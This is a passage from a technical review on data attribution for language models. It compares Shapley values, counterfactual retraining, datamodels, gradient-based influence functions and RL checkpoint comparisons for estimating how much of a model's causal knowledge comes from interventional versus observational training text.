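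Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Nonlinear Axiomatic Attribution for Cooperative Games*, object to linearity, a slightly stronger form of additivity. They construct two score functions for four players. For each function, adding players in order of their Shapley values gives the highest possible total of the scores reached at each step, but for the sum of the two functions it gives the lowest. One alternative they discuss, the least core, sets the shares to minimize the largest amount by which any group of sources receives less than it could score on its own. In the first example the least core also gives I 56 percent. With O split in two it gives 42 percent, compared with 46 for the Shapley value. The dispute over additivity therefore does not affect the two-source example, but it can matter once there are more classes.

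A further difficulty is that shares can be negative. Ghorbani and Zou valued data from 22 British health centres for predicting colon cancer and found that the Nottingham data had a clearly negative value. They suspected this was because age, the strongest predictor in the full data, did not differ significantly between healthy and diagnosed patients there.

The same could happen with the question of whether combined hormone therapy protects the heart. Suppose a model trained on neither source guesses and scores 0.5 on average, a model trained on O alone is misled and scores 0, and models trained on I alone or on both score 1. The Shapley share of I is then 150 percent and that of O is −50 percent. These shares add up to 100 percent, but they are not parts of a whole in the ordinary sense.

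### Which questions count as knowledge

The choice of questions can shift the score towards either source. Suppose that I has a share of 20 percent on questions about how common things are and 90 percent on questions about the effects of interventions, and that training raises the score equally on both kinds. The share of I is then 55 percent on a test with equal numbers of each kind, and 83 percent if nine tenths of the questions are about effects. It would be reasonable to weight questions either by how often people ask them or by how much harm a wrong answer could do.

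Shen, Yang and Liu (2026) showed in *Validation-Induced Shapley Shifts* that Shapley values are sensitive to the test. They kept the training data fixed and added random noise to the test inputs of nearest-neighbour classifiers, which label a new case according to the most similar known cases. The values of the training examples shrank towards zero, and fewer of them were positive. The shift may be a different size for language models, but Shapley values would still depend on the test, because the test is part of the definition of v.

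Researchers also have to decide whether a correct answer shows knowledge. *Measuring Causal Effects of Data Statistics on Language Model's 'Factual' Predictions* (Elazar, Kassner and colleagues, 2022) found evidence that when models fill in blanks such as Barack Obama's birthplace, they rely partly on which words often occur together in the training text, whatever relation the sentence expresses. A model could link hormones to breast cancer in the same way, without having learned which way the effect goes. A test that requires consistent answers to reworded and negated questions would not count this as knowledge, so using one could change the shares attributed to experiment and observation.

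### Accuracy or bits

Accuracy is the fraction of answers that are correct. Log-loss is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the correct answer, so it also takes the model's confidence into account. It is measured in bits when the logarithm is base 2. Changing the base multiplies every score by the same factor and so doesn't change the shares, but switching from accuracy to log-loss can change them a great deal.

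Suppose a question has 16 possible answers. Observational text rules out all but 8, interventional text rules out all but 2, and together they leave only the correct one. The model spreads its probability evenly over the answers that remain and picks one at random.

| Training data | Answers left | Expected accuracy | Bits gained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 16 | 0.0625 | 0 |
| O alone | 8 | 0.125 | 1 |
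| I alone | 2 | 0.5 | 3 |
| Both | 1 | 1 | 4 |

Measured in bits, the gains from the sources add up, and the share of I is 75 percent whether it is calculated from what I achieves alone, by Shapley value or by removal. Measured in accuracy, the same model gives I a share of 47 percent from what it achieves alone, 70 percent by Shapley value and 93 percent by removal. The sources are independent in bits but complementary in accuracy, so whether sources are redundant or complementary depends partly on the unit.

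Diehl and Wilson (2025) make this point more generally in *Semivalue-based data valuation is arbitrary and gameable*. Any transformation that preserves the order of the scores, such as taking the square root of the average squared error, leads to the same choice of best model, but it can still shift credit between the training examples.

### Removing text or replacing it

Removing I also makes the corpus shorter. If trial reports made up half of the text, a model trained without them would do worse partly because it was trained on less English. Researchers can keep the length of training fixed by adding filler text, but they then have to choose the filler. Additional observational text may teach some of the same facts. Repeating the text already in O gives it extra weight. Rewriting the trial reports to keep their vocabulary but omit their results comes closest to isolating the effect of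 the experiments' findings. If the filler raises the score without I from 0.6 to 0.7, the share of I by removal drops from 25 to 12.5 percent, because it now measures the advantage of I over the filler rather than everything I contributed.

*An Asymptotic Analysis of the Shapley Value for Dataset Valuation* (Tamine, Vono and colleagues, 2026) assumes that the score depends only on the mix of data, not the amount. Adding a source of any size with exactly the same mix as the pool then leaves the score unchanged. The assumption makes pools with many contributors easier to analyse, but it fits language models poorly, since they usually improve with more text of the same kind.

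If interventional documents are only 2 percent of a corpus, a model trained on I alone may barely learn to write, and v(I) will be close to zero because there is too little text. Diehl and Wilson point out that the original learning task only determines how to train on the full dataset, so an analyst has to decide what to do with very small subsets, for example whether to train a simpler model or treat the subset as worthless. In their experiments on credit data, this decision alone could change the Shapley value of the median person's record by about five times the average value.

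Removing a single record largely avoids this problem because almost the full dataset remains, but removing all of O does not, because only I is left. Researchers could instead first train every model on neutral text, such as novels, so that v(none) describes a model that can read but has seen neither kind of evidence. O would then get less credit for teaching vocabulary, and sources that had seemed complementary might no longer be.

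The question may also be about one particular model or about a way of training models. Two runs on the same data can produce different models, so an average of v(S) over many runs describes the way of training. *Data Shapley in One Training Run* (2024) makes this distinction and offers a method for the particular model, but notes that retraining is better suited to studying the learning process in general.

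### What a better instrument would not settle

Suppose we knew exactly how any model would answer any question after training on any part of the corpus. We could then tell whether O alone was enough to teach a given fact, and whether another fact required both sources. We would still have to define the share by choosing how to divide credit for facts that either source could teach, which questions to ask, whether to count in accuracy or bits, and what to put in place of removed text. *Shapley-based Data Valuation for LLM Alignment via Sequential Preference Optimization* (2025) likewise notes that the value of language-model training data depends on both the score and the weighting one chooses.

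The purpose of the question can often determine which definition to use. A developer considering dropping trial reports needs the loss on removal, measured with the filler that would actually replace them. One who wants to build a model from trial reports alone needs v(I). The Shapley value suits people who have to divide a fixed payment. A user deciding whether to trust an answer about hormones has little use for an overall share, and would do better to ask whether the model would have answered differently without the interventional evidence on hormones.

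When several definitions suit the purpose, researchers can check how much the choice matters. Tamine, Vono and Heymann (2025), in *On the Impact of the Utility in Semivalue-based Data Valuation*, propose a measure of how far data values shift when the score changes. If the share of I falls between 70 and 75 percent under all reasonable definitions, the choice hardly matters. If it ranges from 25 to 87.5 percent, as in the first example, publishing the four scores for each group of questions is more informative than publishing a percentage. Researchers can obtain those scores by training several models or by approximating the results from gradients, as the software described in *dattri-LLM* (Liu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) does. Both methods are expensive for the largest models.

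## Comparing models trained on different data

The most direct way to find out what a model learned from one part of its training data is to retrain it without that part and compare the two models. This method, *counterfactual retraining*, produces scores like v(both) and v(O) by training the corresponding models.

### Retraining step by step

Suppose a researcher wants to know whether a model's answers about hormones and heart disease depend on trial reports. She needs a checkpoint (a copy of the weights saved partway through training) and the exact text the model read next, in order. She writes her questions and searches that text for reports of hormone trials. She replaces each report with unrelated text of the same length or rewrites it without its results. She then resumes training from the checkpoint with everything else unchanged, and puts her questions to both the original model and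 the new one.

A model's initial weights and the order of its training documents usually depend on a random seed, so two models trained on the same text can give different answers. A researcher should therefore train several copies on the original text and several on the altered text, then compare the averages of the two groups. If the difference between the averages is large relative to the spread within each group, the altered documents are the likely cause.

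Comparing models trained on different data is an experiment on the model, just as the hormone trial was an experiment on women. The observational alternative is to count how often each fact appears in a corpus and check whether already trained models are more accurate on the frequent ones. That comparison is confounded because the most frequent facts tend to be about famous people and places, and a model can infer a lot about them from other text.

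Researchers judge attribution methods that need less compute against retraining, because the goal of attribution is to find how an answer would change if certain data were missing, and retraining actually removes the data. A gradient-based method only predicts the result of retraining. However, that result depends on the replacement text and the choice of questions, and it can be noisy when only a few copies of the model are trained.

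### Removing and adding documents

*Rewriting History* (Nadkarni, Elazar and colleagues, 2025) applied this procedure to the 1-billion and 7-billion parameter versions of OLMo 2, a family of language models whose developers published the training data, intermediate checkpoints and final weights.

Their first test covered simple facts, such as Athens being the capital of Greece. They picked facts that a model first got right at one checkpoint and still got right much later, and altered the stretch of training text just before that first success. When they replaced every document that mentioned both names (up to 4.7 percent of the documents in that stretch), accuracy on those facts fell but stayed 31 to 67 points above what a model would score by always giving the most common answer. Replacing every document that mentioned either name stopped the learning completely, but it meant changing 17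 to 44 percent of the documents. Accuracy on all other facts hardly changed.

Exam questions are harder to match to documents because they often contain no pair of names to search for. The researchers searched in two ways, by keyword and by similarity of meaning, and replaced the 1,000 documents that best matched each question. In a reverse test, they took questions the model would only learn to answer in the next stretch of text and moved the matching documents earlier. The table gives the percentage of correct answers for the keyword search, averaged over three runs.

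| Exam | Weights | Learned questions, original text | Learned questions, documents removed | Unlearned questions, original text | Unlearned questions, documents added |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU (57 subjects) | 1 billion | 89.8 | 76.0 | 21.3 | 29.1 |
| MMLU (57 subjects) | 7 billion | 84.8 | 46.8 | 13.6 | 53.7 |
| OpenBookQA (science) | 1 billion | 88.7 | 70.2 | 15.2 | 22.7 |
| OpenBookQA (science) | 7 billion | 78.0 | 65.3 | 14.9 | 34.5 |
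| SciQ (science) | 1 billion | 89.8 | 48.3 | 20.4 | 47.1 |
| SciQ (science) | 7 billion | 80.6 | 50.6 | 11.9 | 59.4 |

The main finding is that a model may not learn from relevant documents added to its training data, and may still learn when they are removed. Every model trained without the relevant documents still scored far above the 25 to 28 percent that always choosing the most common answer would give. Adding documents brought the smaller model barely above that level on MMLU and left it below that level on OpenBookQA.

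There are several possible reasons. The model may have learned part of the answer from earlier text, which the researchers left unchanged, or combined information from several documents that each look irrelevant on their own. The searches were also imprecise. The researchers used GPT-5, an OpenAI model, to judge the matched documents, and it found enough information to answer the question in only 10 to 61 percent of them, depending on the exam and the search method. Its agreement with a human judge was moderate. A researcher who used the error-prone classifier described earlier to remove trial reports would have the same problem.

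Chance affects the scores even when the text is unchanged. By construction, the original run answered every "learned" question correctly, yet reruns on identical text got only 78 to 90 percent right. Nadkarni and colleagues attribute the variation between identical runs to noise from spreading the computation over many processors. They did not vary the random seed, so the true spread is probably larger than they report. Some question sets were also small. The smaller model had only 47 learned questions on OpenBookQA, so its drop of 18.5 points corresponds to about nine questions.

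All these results come from early in training. The larger model's retraining, for example, started at step 2,000 or 3,000 and lasted 150 steps. The results show that particular documents affect when a model learns a fact, but a finished model has had many more chances to learn it. The same procedure could in principle cover a complete training run, but that would take far more compute.

### Rewriting instead of removing

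In another test in the same study, Nadkarni and colleagues changed much less text, under 1 percent of the tokens. The models tended to assume that "she" referred to the person in a stereotypically female profession and "he" to the person in a stereotypically male one. This bias decreased when the researchers swapped the pronouns in documents that mentioned such professions.

The same approach could separate two questions about trial reports, which removing the reports altogether can't do. Deleting only the results from each report tests whether the model learned from the findings. Keeping the results but saying that the women chose their tablets, instead of being assigned them at random, tests whether the model's answer depends on how the investigators obtained the results. A model that gave the same answer after this second change would have learned the hazard ratio without giving it any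 extra weight for coming from an experiment.

### Datamodels

Each retraining tests one removal, and a researcher interested in thousands of documents can't afford a separate run for every combination. *Datamodels*, a method that Ilyas and colleagues introduced in 2022, use random subsets instead. The researcher draws a random part of the training data, trains a model on it and records its score on a question. After many repetitions, she fits a regression that predicts the score from the list of included examples:

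score(S) ≈ w₀ + Σ wᵢ · 1[i ∈ S]

The term 1[i ∈ S] equals 1 if example i was in the subset S and 0 otherwise, so the coefficient wᵢ estimates how much including that example raises the score. Each question needs its own regression, but all the regressions can use the same trained models. The researcher can check a regression by using it to predict the scores of models she did not use to fit it.

In the earlier example with overlapping sources, the model scored 0 when trained on neither source, 0.6 on O, 0.7 on I and 0.8 on both. A regression that weights these four cases equally has coefficients of 0.35 for O and 0.45 for I, which are their Shapley values. But it predicts 0.925 for a model trained on both sources, rather than the true 0.8, because a sum can't express the overlap. The coefficients also depend on how the researcher draws the subsets. If she includes each source with 90 percent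 probability, the coefficient for I drops to 0.25, close to the 0.2 by which the score falls when she removes I from the full data.

Adding a term for the presence of both sources, with a coefficient of −0.5, makes the fit exact. Two sources need only one such term, but covering every pair among 1,000 blocks of text would take 499,500. Even without these terms, the method takes a lot of compute. Bordt and Pawelczyk note in *Train Once, Answer All* (2025) that attribution methods have traditionally required tens to thousands of retrained models.

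### Ten experiments in one training run

Bordt and Pawelczyk reduced the cost by putting many experiments into the same training run. They trained a version of OLMo 2 with 1.5 billion weights from scratch on 210 billion tokens. Ten experiments, on topics including memorization, reasoning and deliberate poisoning of the data, together changed 1.8 percent of those tokens. The original OLMo 2 model, used for comparison, scored 55.5 percent on 10,000 exam questions unrelated to the experiments, and the altered model scored 55.2 percent, so the changes did little general harm.

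One experiment added texts about invented people and things. Every 1,000 steps, a program checked how well the model knew the inserted facts and adjusted how often the upcoming text mentioned them. At the end, the model answered 25 percent of the questions about these facts correctly. Another experiment added the answers to exam questions to the training text. Repeating them four times raised the model's score on those questions by about one percentage point, and repeating them 144 times raised it by 19. Five of the ten experiments repeated earlier studies that had used separate runs, and all five gave the same qualitative results.

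The method is valid only if the experiments do not interfere with each other, meaning that training on one experiment's material does not change another's outcome. To test for interference in advance, the researchers took an intermediate checkpoint of the original OLMo 2 model, trained it briefly with about 1 percent of the text replaced by material from one experiment, and measured the outcomes of all the experiments. They repeated this process for each experiment, then did one more run with all the material at once.

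The test can detect interference where one would expect it. Training on the answers to ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions, raised accuracy on the harder set ARC-Challenge by 6.2 points. The test found no significant interference for the ten experiments, although it was unsuitable for the one on verbatim memorization. A short test could still miss effects that build up over a long training run.

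Researchers can't simply use this method to compare all the observational text in a corpus with all the interventional text. The method requires the interaction s between experiments to be close to zero, but the share is in dispute only when s is not close to zero. Bordt and Pawelczyk advise caution when two experiments target similar behaviour or change a large fraction of the data.

However, the method looks promising for new facts. A researcher could invent 400 drugs, split them into four equal groups, and add surveys about the first group to the training data, trials about the second, both about the third, and nothing about the fourth. A single training run would then yield all four scores, as long as what the model learned about one drug did not affect its answers about the others. The scores would describe how the model learns from added evidence, but not where its existing knowledge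 came from.

### Before and after reinforcement learning

Developers routinely keep checkpoints from before and after reinforcement learning, and these can also be compared. During reinforcement learning, the model acts and training reinforces the actions that score well. The difference between the checkpoints might therefore seem to measure what the model learned from its own interventions.

In mathematics and programming, developers mostly use reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which an automatic check, such as a comparison with the known answer, supplies the score. Researchers disagree about whether this teaches a model new abilities or only makes it use abilities from pretraining more reliably. Much of the evidence concerns *pass@k*, the probability that at least one of k attempts at a problem succeeds. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, then

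pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

A model that solves a problem in 1 percent of attempts has a pass@1 of 1 percent but a pass@256 of 92 percent. A large k therefore shows whether a model that usually fails can solve the problem at all.

Yue and colleagues reported in 2025 that base models catch up with their versions trained by reinforcement learning when both are given many attempts at each problem. *What RL Brings to Reasoning* (2026) cites this as a sign that reinforcement learning mainly makes models produce solutions they could already find. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) adds that it sometimes narrows the range of problems a model can solve.

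Training can raise a model's average score while reducing the range of problems it can solve. In an invented example, a base model solves problem A in 30 percent of attempts and problem B in 2 percent. After training, it solves A in 90 percent of attempts and never solves B. Its average pass@1 rises from 16 to 45 percent, but its average pass@256 falls from almost 100 to 50 percent.

The proposed explanation is that the model learns from its own attempts, so training has no success to reinforce when every attempt at a problem fails. The paper on curricula argues that such problems need some outside structure before the model can learn anything from rewards.

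*New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) defends the opposite view. It cites studies in which pass@k rose substantially after training, and argues that models build new solutions by getting better at the steps. If a problem has ten steps and the base model gets each one right half the time, it solves the problem about once in 1,000 attempts. If practice on easier problems raises the success rate per step to 90 percent, the model solves the whole problem in about 35 percent of attempts. Whether this is a new ability or an improved old one partly depends on how one defines "new", since the model could already perform every step.

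Pass@k can't fully settle the matter either. A language model gives every possible text some probability, so any model would eventually succeed with enough attempts, and "could not solve" only means "did not solve in the attempts allowed". Pass@k also counts lucky guesses. For example, if the answer is a whole number from 1 to 100, random guessing gives a pass@256 of 92 percent.

*What RL Brings to Reasoning* (October 2026) still describes the question as debated. It tests the competing explanations by intervening on a base model as it works on hard competition problems, to measure how much of the gain comes from the opening of a solution and how much from later tokens.

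On either view, reinforcement learning depends on what the model learned in pretraining. A model with random weights would almost never write a correct proof, so reinforcement learning alone would score close to zero. It would get almost no credit if we measured what each source achieves alone, but credit for the entire gain if we measured how much performance drops when a source is removed.

### Training models on causal questions

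Two recent studies applied such training to questions about cause and effect. In *Can Post-Training Transform LLMs into Causal Reasoners?*, Chen, Chen and Lu (2026) built CauGym, a collection of questions about invented worlds of ten yes-or-no variables. Each question states causal links and probabilities, and the model has to calculate a quantity such as the average effect of one variable on another. The researchers gave a model of 14 billion weights a small number of worked solutions, then compared five kinds of further training. The best was GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning that reinforces attempts scoring above the average for the same question.

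The table gives accuracy on a separate test. The last column covers one of the test's seven tasks, the *probability of necessity*, which is the probability that an outcome would not have happened without its cause.

| Model | All seven tasks | Probability of necessity |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 27.2% | 1.4% |
| After a few worked solutions | 51.0% | 78.8% |
| After further worked solutions | 70.2% | 85.8% |
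| After GRPO instead of further solutions | 93.5% | 92.8% |

OpenAI's o3, a model widely used in 2025, scored 55.4 percent. The study's text at one point describes GRPO's 42.5-point gain as an improvement over the original model, but the table shows that the gain is over the model that had already been given a few worked solutions.

The models trained with reinforcement learning also seem to have learned more than the wording of the questions. When the researchers removed the instruction that named the quantity to calculate, the models trained with GRPO and PPO, a related method, still averaged 89.6 percent, while the model that had seen only worked solutions fell to 39.5 percent. On questions that lacked necessary information, where the correct response was to report that something was missing, the GRPO model scored 86.5 percent.

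The model read the invented worlds' causal links in the question, wrote an answer and received a score, but it never intervened in those worlds. This was active learning, because the scores depended on the model's own answers. The model learned to calculate an effect from stated causes, but it gained no evidence about the effects of hormones or anything else in the real world.

Lu, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Generalization of RLVR Using Causal Reasoning as a Testbed*, found that reinforcement learning does not always beat training on the correct answers. They trained Qwen2.5 models with 3, 7 and 32 billion weights on questions from each level of Pearl's hierarchy (association, intervention and counterfactuals), using 8,000 questions per level. Each question gave the complete causal model. When they tested each model on the level it had been trained on, reinforcement learning did better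 on association and intervention questions for the two larger models. It did worse on counterfactual questions at every size, and on all questions for the smallest model.

Lu and colleagues attribute this partly to how well a model could reason before training. Afterward, the smallest model stopped writing out the necessary calculation and just stated an answer. Because the question supplies the whole causal model, the levels no longer differ in the knowledge they require. Questions about association were usually harder than those about intervention because they took more calculation. Good results on "interventional questions" in such a test therefore do not show that a model has learned from interventional evidence.

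### Predicting the results of experiments

A more direct test is whether records of past experiments help a model predict the results of new ones. In *Language Models as AI Research World Models*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) collected 2,653 records of experiments on AI systems, which used about 172,000 hours of computing on H100 chips. The records are interventional evidence because each experiment changed something about a fixed starting recipe, such as the learning rate or the data mixture, and measured how performance changed.

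Claude Opus 5, an Anthropic model, predicted the results of experiments it had not seen, with and without earlier records in its prompt. Its ranking of the experiments was scored by rank correlation, which is 1 for a perfect ranking and 0 for one unrelated to the true order. Across five research settings, records from the same setting raised the average correlation from 0.51 to 0.77. Records from other settings also helped, raising the average from 0.63 to 0.73 across five settings that involved pretraining.

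In one of these settings, the researchers compared 13 language models with and without records. The worst model with records had a correlation of 0.64, slightly higher than the best model without them, at 0.62. Longer reasoning raised Claude Opus 5's correlation only from 0.61 to 0.65, whereas records raised it to 0.89 even with little reasoning.

This comparison is better controlled than one between checkpoints, because the weights and the question stay the same and only the records change. But no model trained on the records, so it measures the value of evidence in the prompt. It also compares interventional records with no records. Testing whether it matters that the records are interventional would require a third condition with equally long observational records, such as a list of the recipes that different laboratories chose and the results they got.

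The study also illustrates how experimental evidence depends on background knowledge. Muon is an algorithm for updating a model's weights during training. Experiments with Muon had produced gains in several settings, so a simple method that averages the most similar records predicted that a variant of Muon would also help in a setting called Nanochat. The variant made performance worse because Nanochat already used Muon. Claude Opus 5 predicted this result almost exactly without any records, presumably because it had learned enough about Muon in training.

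*Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026), by the Qwen team at the Chinese company Alibaba, describes a way to train the results of actions into a model's weights. The team collected more than 10 million records of agents using terminals, web browsers, phones and other environments, and trained models to predict what the environment returned after each action, which basic reinforcement learning does not do. The team reports that this training also prepared models well for acting, improving their results on seven tests of agents.

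Much of this was passive learning from interventions by other people and programs, who did not choose their commands at random. Somebody may restart a server because a colleague phoned to say it was down, and the session record won't include the call. A model trained on such records could learn to associate restarts with broken servers, the same kind of confounding as in the nurses' data. If an agent based its decisions only on what the record shows, the model can take the whole record into account and the problem largely disappears.

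### What else changes between two checkpoints

The difference between checkpoints from before and after reinforcement learning has several causes besides the results the model saw, and one of them is format. In CauGym, accuracy on the probability of necessity rose from 1.4 to 78.8 percent after the model was given a few worked solutions, before any reinforcement learning. The model had probably learned which formula the test required and how to present the result. If a developer had skipped the worked solutions, reinforcement learning might have taught the same conventions, and the whole gain would have seemed to come from the model's own actions.

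Training also often changes how much a model writes before it answers. Lu and colleagues found that a 32-billion-parameter model told to reason did better than the same model trained to answer directly. The objective differs too, since pretraining rewards likely text and reinforcement learning rewards high scores. A model may have known a fact before reinforcement learning but rarely stated it, because web pages typically continued with something else.

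Developers could separate some of these causes with additional runs. In the study by Lu and colleagues, 80 percent of the reward was for a correct answer and 20 percent for the right format. A control model could receive the same format reward, with the correctness rewards shuffled at random among its attempts. It would practise the same questions and learn the format, but get no information about which answers were right. Comparing the two models at equal answer length would then control for most of the difference in effort. Developers could also train another copy on the first model's attempts and scores as ordinary text, to test whether acting itself matters.

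These controls would be practical for small models, and a developer could run them on larger ones with more compute. They would estimate how much one particular pretrained model gained from the results of its own actions. They would not measure the full contribution of interventional evidence, because both checkpoints had already learned from trial reports and debugging threads in the pretraining corpus.

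## Estimating the influence of training data from gradients

Retraining a large model without its trial reports would take about as much computation as training it the first time, so researchers have looked for ways to predict the result from the model they already have. The best-known tool is the *influence function*, an idea from statistics that Koh and Liang applied to neural networks in 2017. It uses gradients. The gradient of a quantity lists, for each weight, how fast that quantity changes as the weight increases.

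### Deriving the influence function

Let L(z, θ) be the loss on training example z when the model has weights θ. Training looks for the weights θ* that minimize the average loss over N examples. Now give one example, zᵢ, a little extra weight ε and train again. The new weights θ(ε) minimize

(1/N) Σ L(zⱼ, θ) + ε · L(zᵢ, θ).

The gradient is zero at a minimum, so

(1/N) Σ ∇L(zⱼ, θ(ε)) + ε · ∇L(zᵢ, θ(ε)) = 0.

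Differentiating with respect to ε, at ε = 0, gives

H · dθ/dε + ∇L(zᵢ, θ*) = 0, and therefore dθ/dε = −H⁻¹ ∇L(zᵢ, θ*).

H is the *Hessian*, the table of second derivatives of the average loss, which describes how sharply the loss curves in each direction. The last step goes from the weights to an answer. Let f(θ) be the log-probability that the model gives the correct answer to a question about hormones. By the chain rule,

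influence of zᵢ on f = df/dε = −∇f(θ*)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(zᵢ, θ*).

*From Reweighting to Rewriting* (Luo, Wang and colleagues, 2026) sets out the derivation in this form. The query gradient ∇f is the direction of weight change that makes the correct answer more probable. The example gradient, with its minus sign, is the direction in which training on zᵢ moves the weights. The inverse Hessian accounts for the rest of the data. Where the loss curves steeply, a single example hardly moves the weights because doing so would raise the loss on the other examples. A positive influence means that giving the example more weight in training makes the correct answer more probable. Removing the example corresponds to ε = −1/N.

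A model with a single weight, θ, can illustrate the calculation. The weight estimates the relative risk of heart disease on hormones, and the invented training data are eight cohort studies reporting 0.6 each and two trials reporting 1.2 each. With the loss ½(θ − z)², where z is a study's reported risk, training sets θ to the average, 0.72, and the curvature is 1. The gradient for a trial is 0.72 − 1.2 = −0.48, so its influence on θ is +0.48. Removing one of the ten studies changes θ by about a tenth of its influence, so removing a trial should lower θ by 0.048, to 0.672. Retraining on the remaining nine studies would give their average, 0.667.

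### What the derivation assumes

The formula requires that the weights are at a minimum of the loss, that the loss curves upward in every direction around them (otherwise H has no usable inverse), and that the change is small enough for its effect to be approximately linear. Language models don't meet the first two conditions, because developers stop training well before a minimum and the loss of a neural network has flat and downward-curving directions. In practice, researchers add a *damping* term λ to the curvature to make it invertible.

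*Where's the Indirect Evidence?* (2026), which uses influence functions to study how models learn grammar, notes that for neural networks the formula instead approximates the proximal Bregman response function. Roughly, this function describes how a trained model's weights would shift if someone reweighted an example while penalizing any departure from the model's current predictions and weights. Someone who asks where a model's knowledge came from usually wants to know what a model trained without the example would have learned, which can differ from what this function describes even when the calculation is perfect.

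### Avoiding the full Hessian

For a model with 7 billion weights, H has 49 billion billion entries and would fill about 200 exabytes. Most large-scale methods start by replacing it with the damped Gauss–Newton approximation,

H ≈ GᵀG + λI,

where each row of G is the gradient of one training example. This guarantees upward curvature but does not make the table any smaller.

The EK-FAC method shrinks the curvature table by treating each layer of the network separately and building the layer's curvature from two small tables, one for its inputs and one for its outputs. A layer with 768 inputs and 3,072 outputs has 2.4 million weights, so its full table would have 5.6 trillion entries. The two small tables together have about 10 million.

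Random projection reduces the number of entries in each gradient. TRAK multiplies each gradient by a random matrix, which roughly preserves the products used in the influence formula. TrackStar saves memory by projecting each layer's gradient with two small random matrices, and it rescales every gradient to length one. According to *Where's the Indirect Evidence?*, this kind of rescaling favours sentences whose gradients point the same way as the query's, and keeps sentences with large gradients from dominating. However, the score then measures agreement in direction and no longer estimates how much the loss would change if the document were missing, which is a drawback when adding scores up.

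*LoRIF* (Li, Le and colleagues, 2026) reduces the storage that gradients need. With an earlier projection method, scoring 1,000 queries against 233,000 examples took 211 seconds, with 96 percent of it spent loading stored gradients. LoRIF stores each layer's projected gradient as the product of a column and a row, so a 100 by 100 table needs 200 numbers instead of 10,000. It also keeps only the main directions of the curvature. With LoRIF, the same job took seven seconds. The researchers ran it on a model with 70 billion weights and 3.8 million training examples, though these were fine-tuning examples, and a pretraining corpus can contain over a billion documents.

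### Following the training run

Another family of methods drops the assumption that training has reached a minimum and follows the run step by step. Suppose z was in the batch of examples at step t. Leaving it out would have shifted the weights slightly, and every later update would have carried that shift forward. Deng, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *How Faithful Is Trajectory-Based Data Attribution?*, give the standard estimate of the effect on the final loss for a query q:

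change in loss ≈ ηₜ · ∇ℓ(θ_T, q)ᵀ · [(I − η_{T−1}H_{T−1}) ⋯ (I − η_{t+1}H_{t+1})] · ∇ℓ(θₜ, z)

Here η is the learning rate, which sets the size of each step, and each H is the curvature on that step's batch. Each factor in the square brackets describes how one later update shrinks or stretches the shift. The method needs a record of which examples the model saw, in what order and at what learning rate.

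### From document scores to a share

Once a researcher has scored every document in a corpus against a set of causal questions and labelled each one by evidence type, she still has to decide how to treat positive and negative scores.

| | Interventional | Observational | Interventional share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum of positive scores | +30 | +100 | |
| Sum of negative scores | −25 | −90 | |
| Net influence | 5 | 10 | 33% |
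| Gross influence | 55 | 190 | 22% |

*Net influence* is the sum of the scores, with positive and negative scores cancelling, and it estimates the effect of giving the whole class slightly more weight. *Gross influence* is the sum of the scores' absolute values, so it measures how strongly the class pushes the answers in any direction. Neither is obviously the right measure of how much knowledge a class supplied.

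Gross influence includes the noise in the scores, so the noisier the method, the closer the gross share of interventional evidence moves to its share of the documents. If the scores were pure noise with the same spread in both classes, the two shares would be equal, at 2 percent in the earlier invented corpus of a million documents. A very noisy method may therefore still produce a result that looks plausible.

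The net share can be undefined, because the total influence it divides by can be zero. At an exact minimum, the gradients of all the training examples add up to zero, and so do their influences, since giving every document 10 percent more weight leaves the minimum where it was. In the example above, the two trials have a total influence on θ of +0.96 and the eight cohort studies have a total of −0.96. The two totals would cancel in any corpus with only two classes, whatever its documents contained. In practice the total isn't zero, because real models stop short of the minimum and TrackStar rescales the gradients. But a percentage of that total depends partly on when training stopped and how the researcher scaled the gradients.

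The average influence of a group of documents also measures something different from their total influence. *Utility-Aware Data Pricing* (2026), a study of how to value data for language models, scores a source by averaging the influence of its documents. Suppose 20,000 interventional documents have an average score of 0.9, and 980,000 others have an average of 0.1. Interventional evidence would get 90 percent of the credit if we compared averages, but only 16 percent if we compared totals (18,000 against 98,000).

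### Tracing social reasoning in OLMo 3

No published study appears to have calculated what share of a model's knowledge comes from each type of evidence. The closest template is *Where Does Social Reasoning Come From?* (Matlin, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2026), which investigates which kinds of web page support different abilities in OLMo3-7B, a 7-billion-weight model from the research institute Ai2. Ai2 also published the model's training corpus, Dolma 3. *How a Georgia Tech team used the open Olmo stack* (Ai2, 2026) points out that adding up influence only makes sense if one can confirm that the model trained on the documents.

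The corpus has 1.26 billion unique documents. Classifiers sorted 87 percent of them into 576 bins, one for each combination of 24 topics, such as health or literature, and 24 formats, such as news article or documentation. The largest bin held over 100,000 times as many documents as the smallest, so the researchers drew up to 10,000 documents from each, 5.68 million in all. They used TrackStar to score every sampled document against four tests. They treated SocialIQA (everyday social situations) and ARC-Challenge (science problems) as tests of reasoning, and the social sciences and STEM parts of the MMLU exam as tests of knowledge.

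They then averaged the scores within each bin and standardized the averages, so a value of +1 means one standard deviation above the mean across bins for that test. The whole project, including the classification and the later checks, took about 37,000 hours on GPUs equivalent to Nvidia's H200.

Across the 576 bins, the profile for SocialIQA correlated only weakly with those for the other three tests, at 0.06, 0.09 and 0.22. The paper gives the correlations among those three as 0.76 to 0.86 in its text and 0.53 to 0.86 in two captions, and only the wider range fits its summary statistic. The most helpful format was customer support for SocialIQA, at +1.07, and documentation for the other three, at between +1.97 and +2.40. The contrast between social and scientific topics was sharper for the two reasoning tests than for the two knowledge tests.

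The most extreme bin was customer support about literature, mostly book-club questions and answers. It scored +16.0 for SocialIQA but −7.3 for MMLU social sciences and −5.8 for MMLU STEM. The bin has about 34,000 documents, roughly 0.003 percent of the classified corpus. It is so small that it may account for very little of the model's social reasoning, even if a typical page in it helps a great deal.

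Matlin and colleagues tested the scores by making the model *unlearn* documents, which means training it further to get worse at predicting them. Within each topic, they compared unlearning the most influential documents with unlearning random ones. The team's project page, *Capability Provenance in Language Models* (Matlin, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2026), reports how much more damage unlearning the influential documents caused, as medians over 72 pairs.

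| Test | Extra loss of accuracy, in percentage points | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| SocialIQA | 1.60 | 1.3 to 2.2 |
| MMLU STEM | 0.20 | −0.03 to 0.55 |
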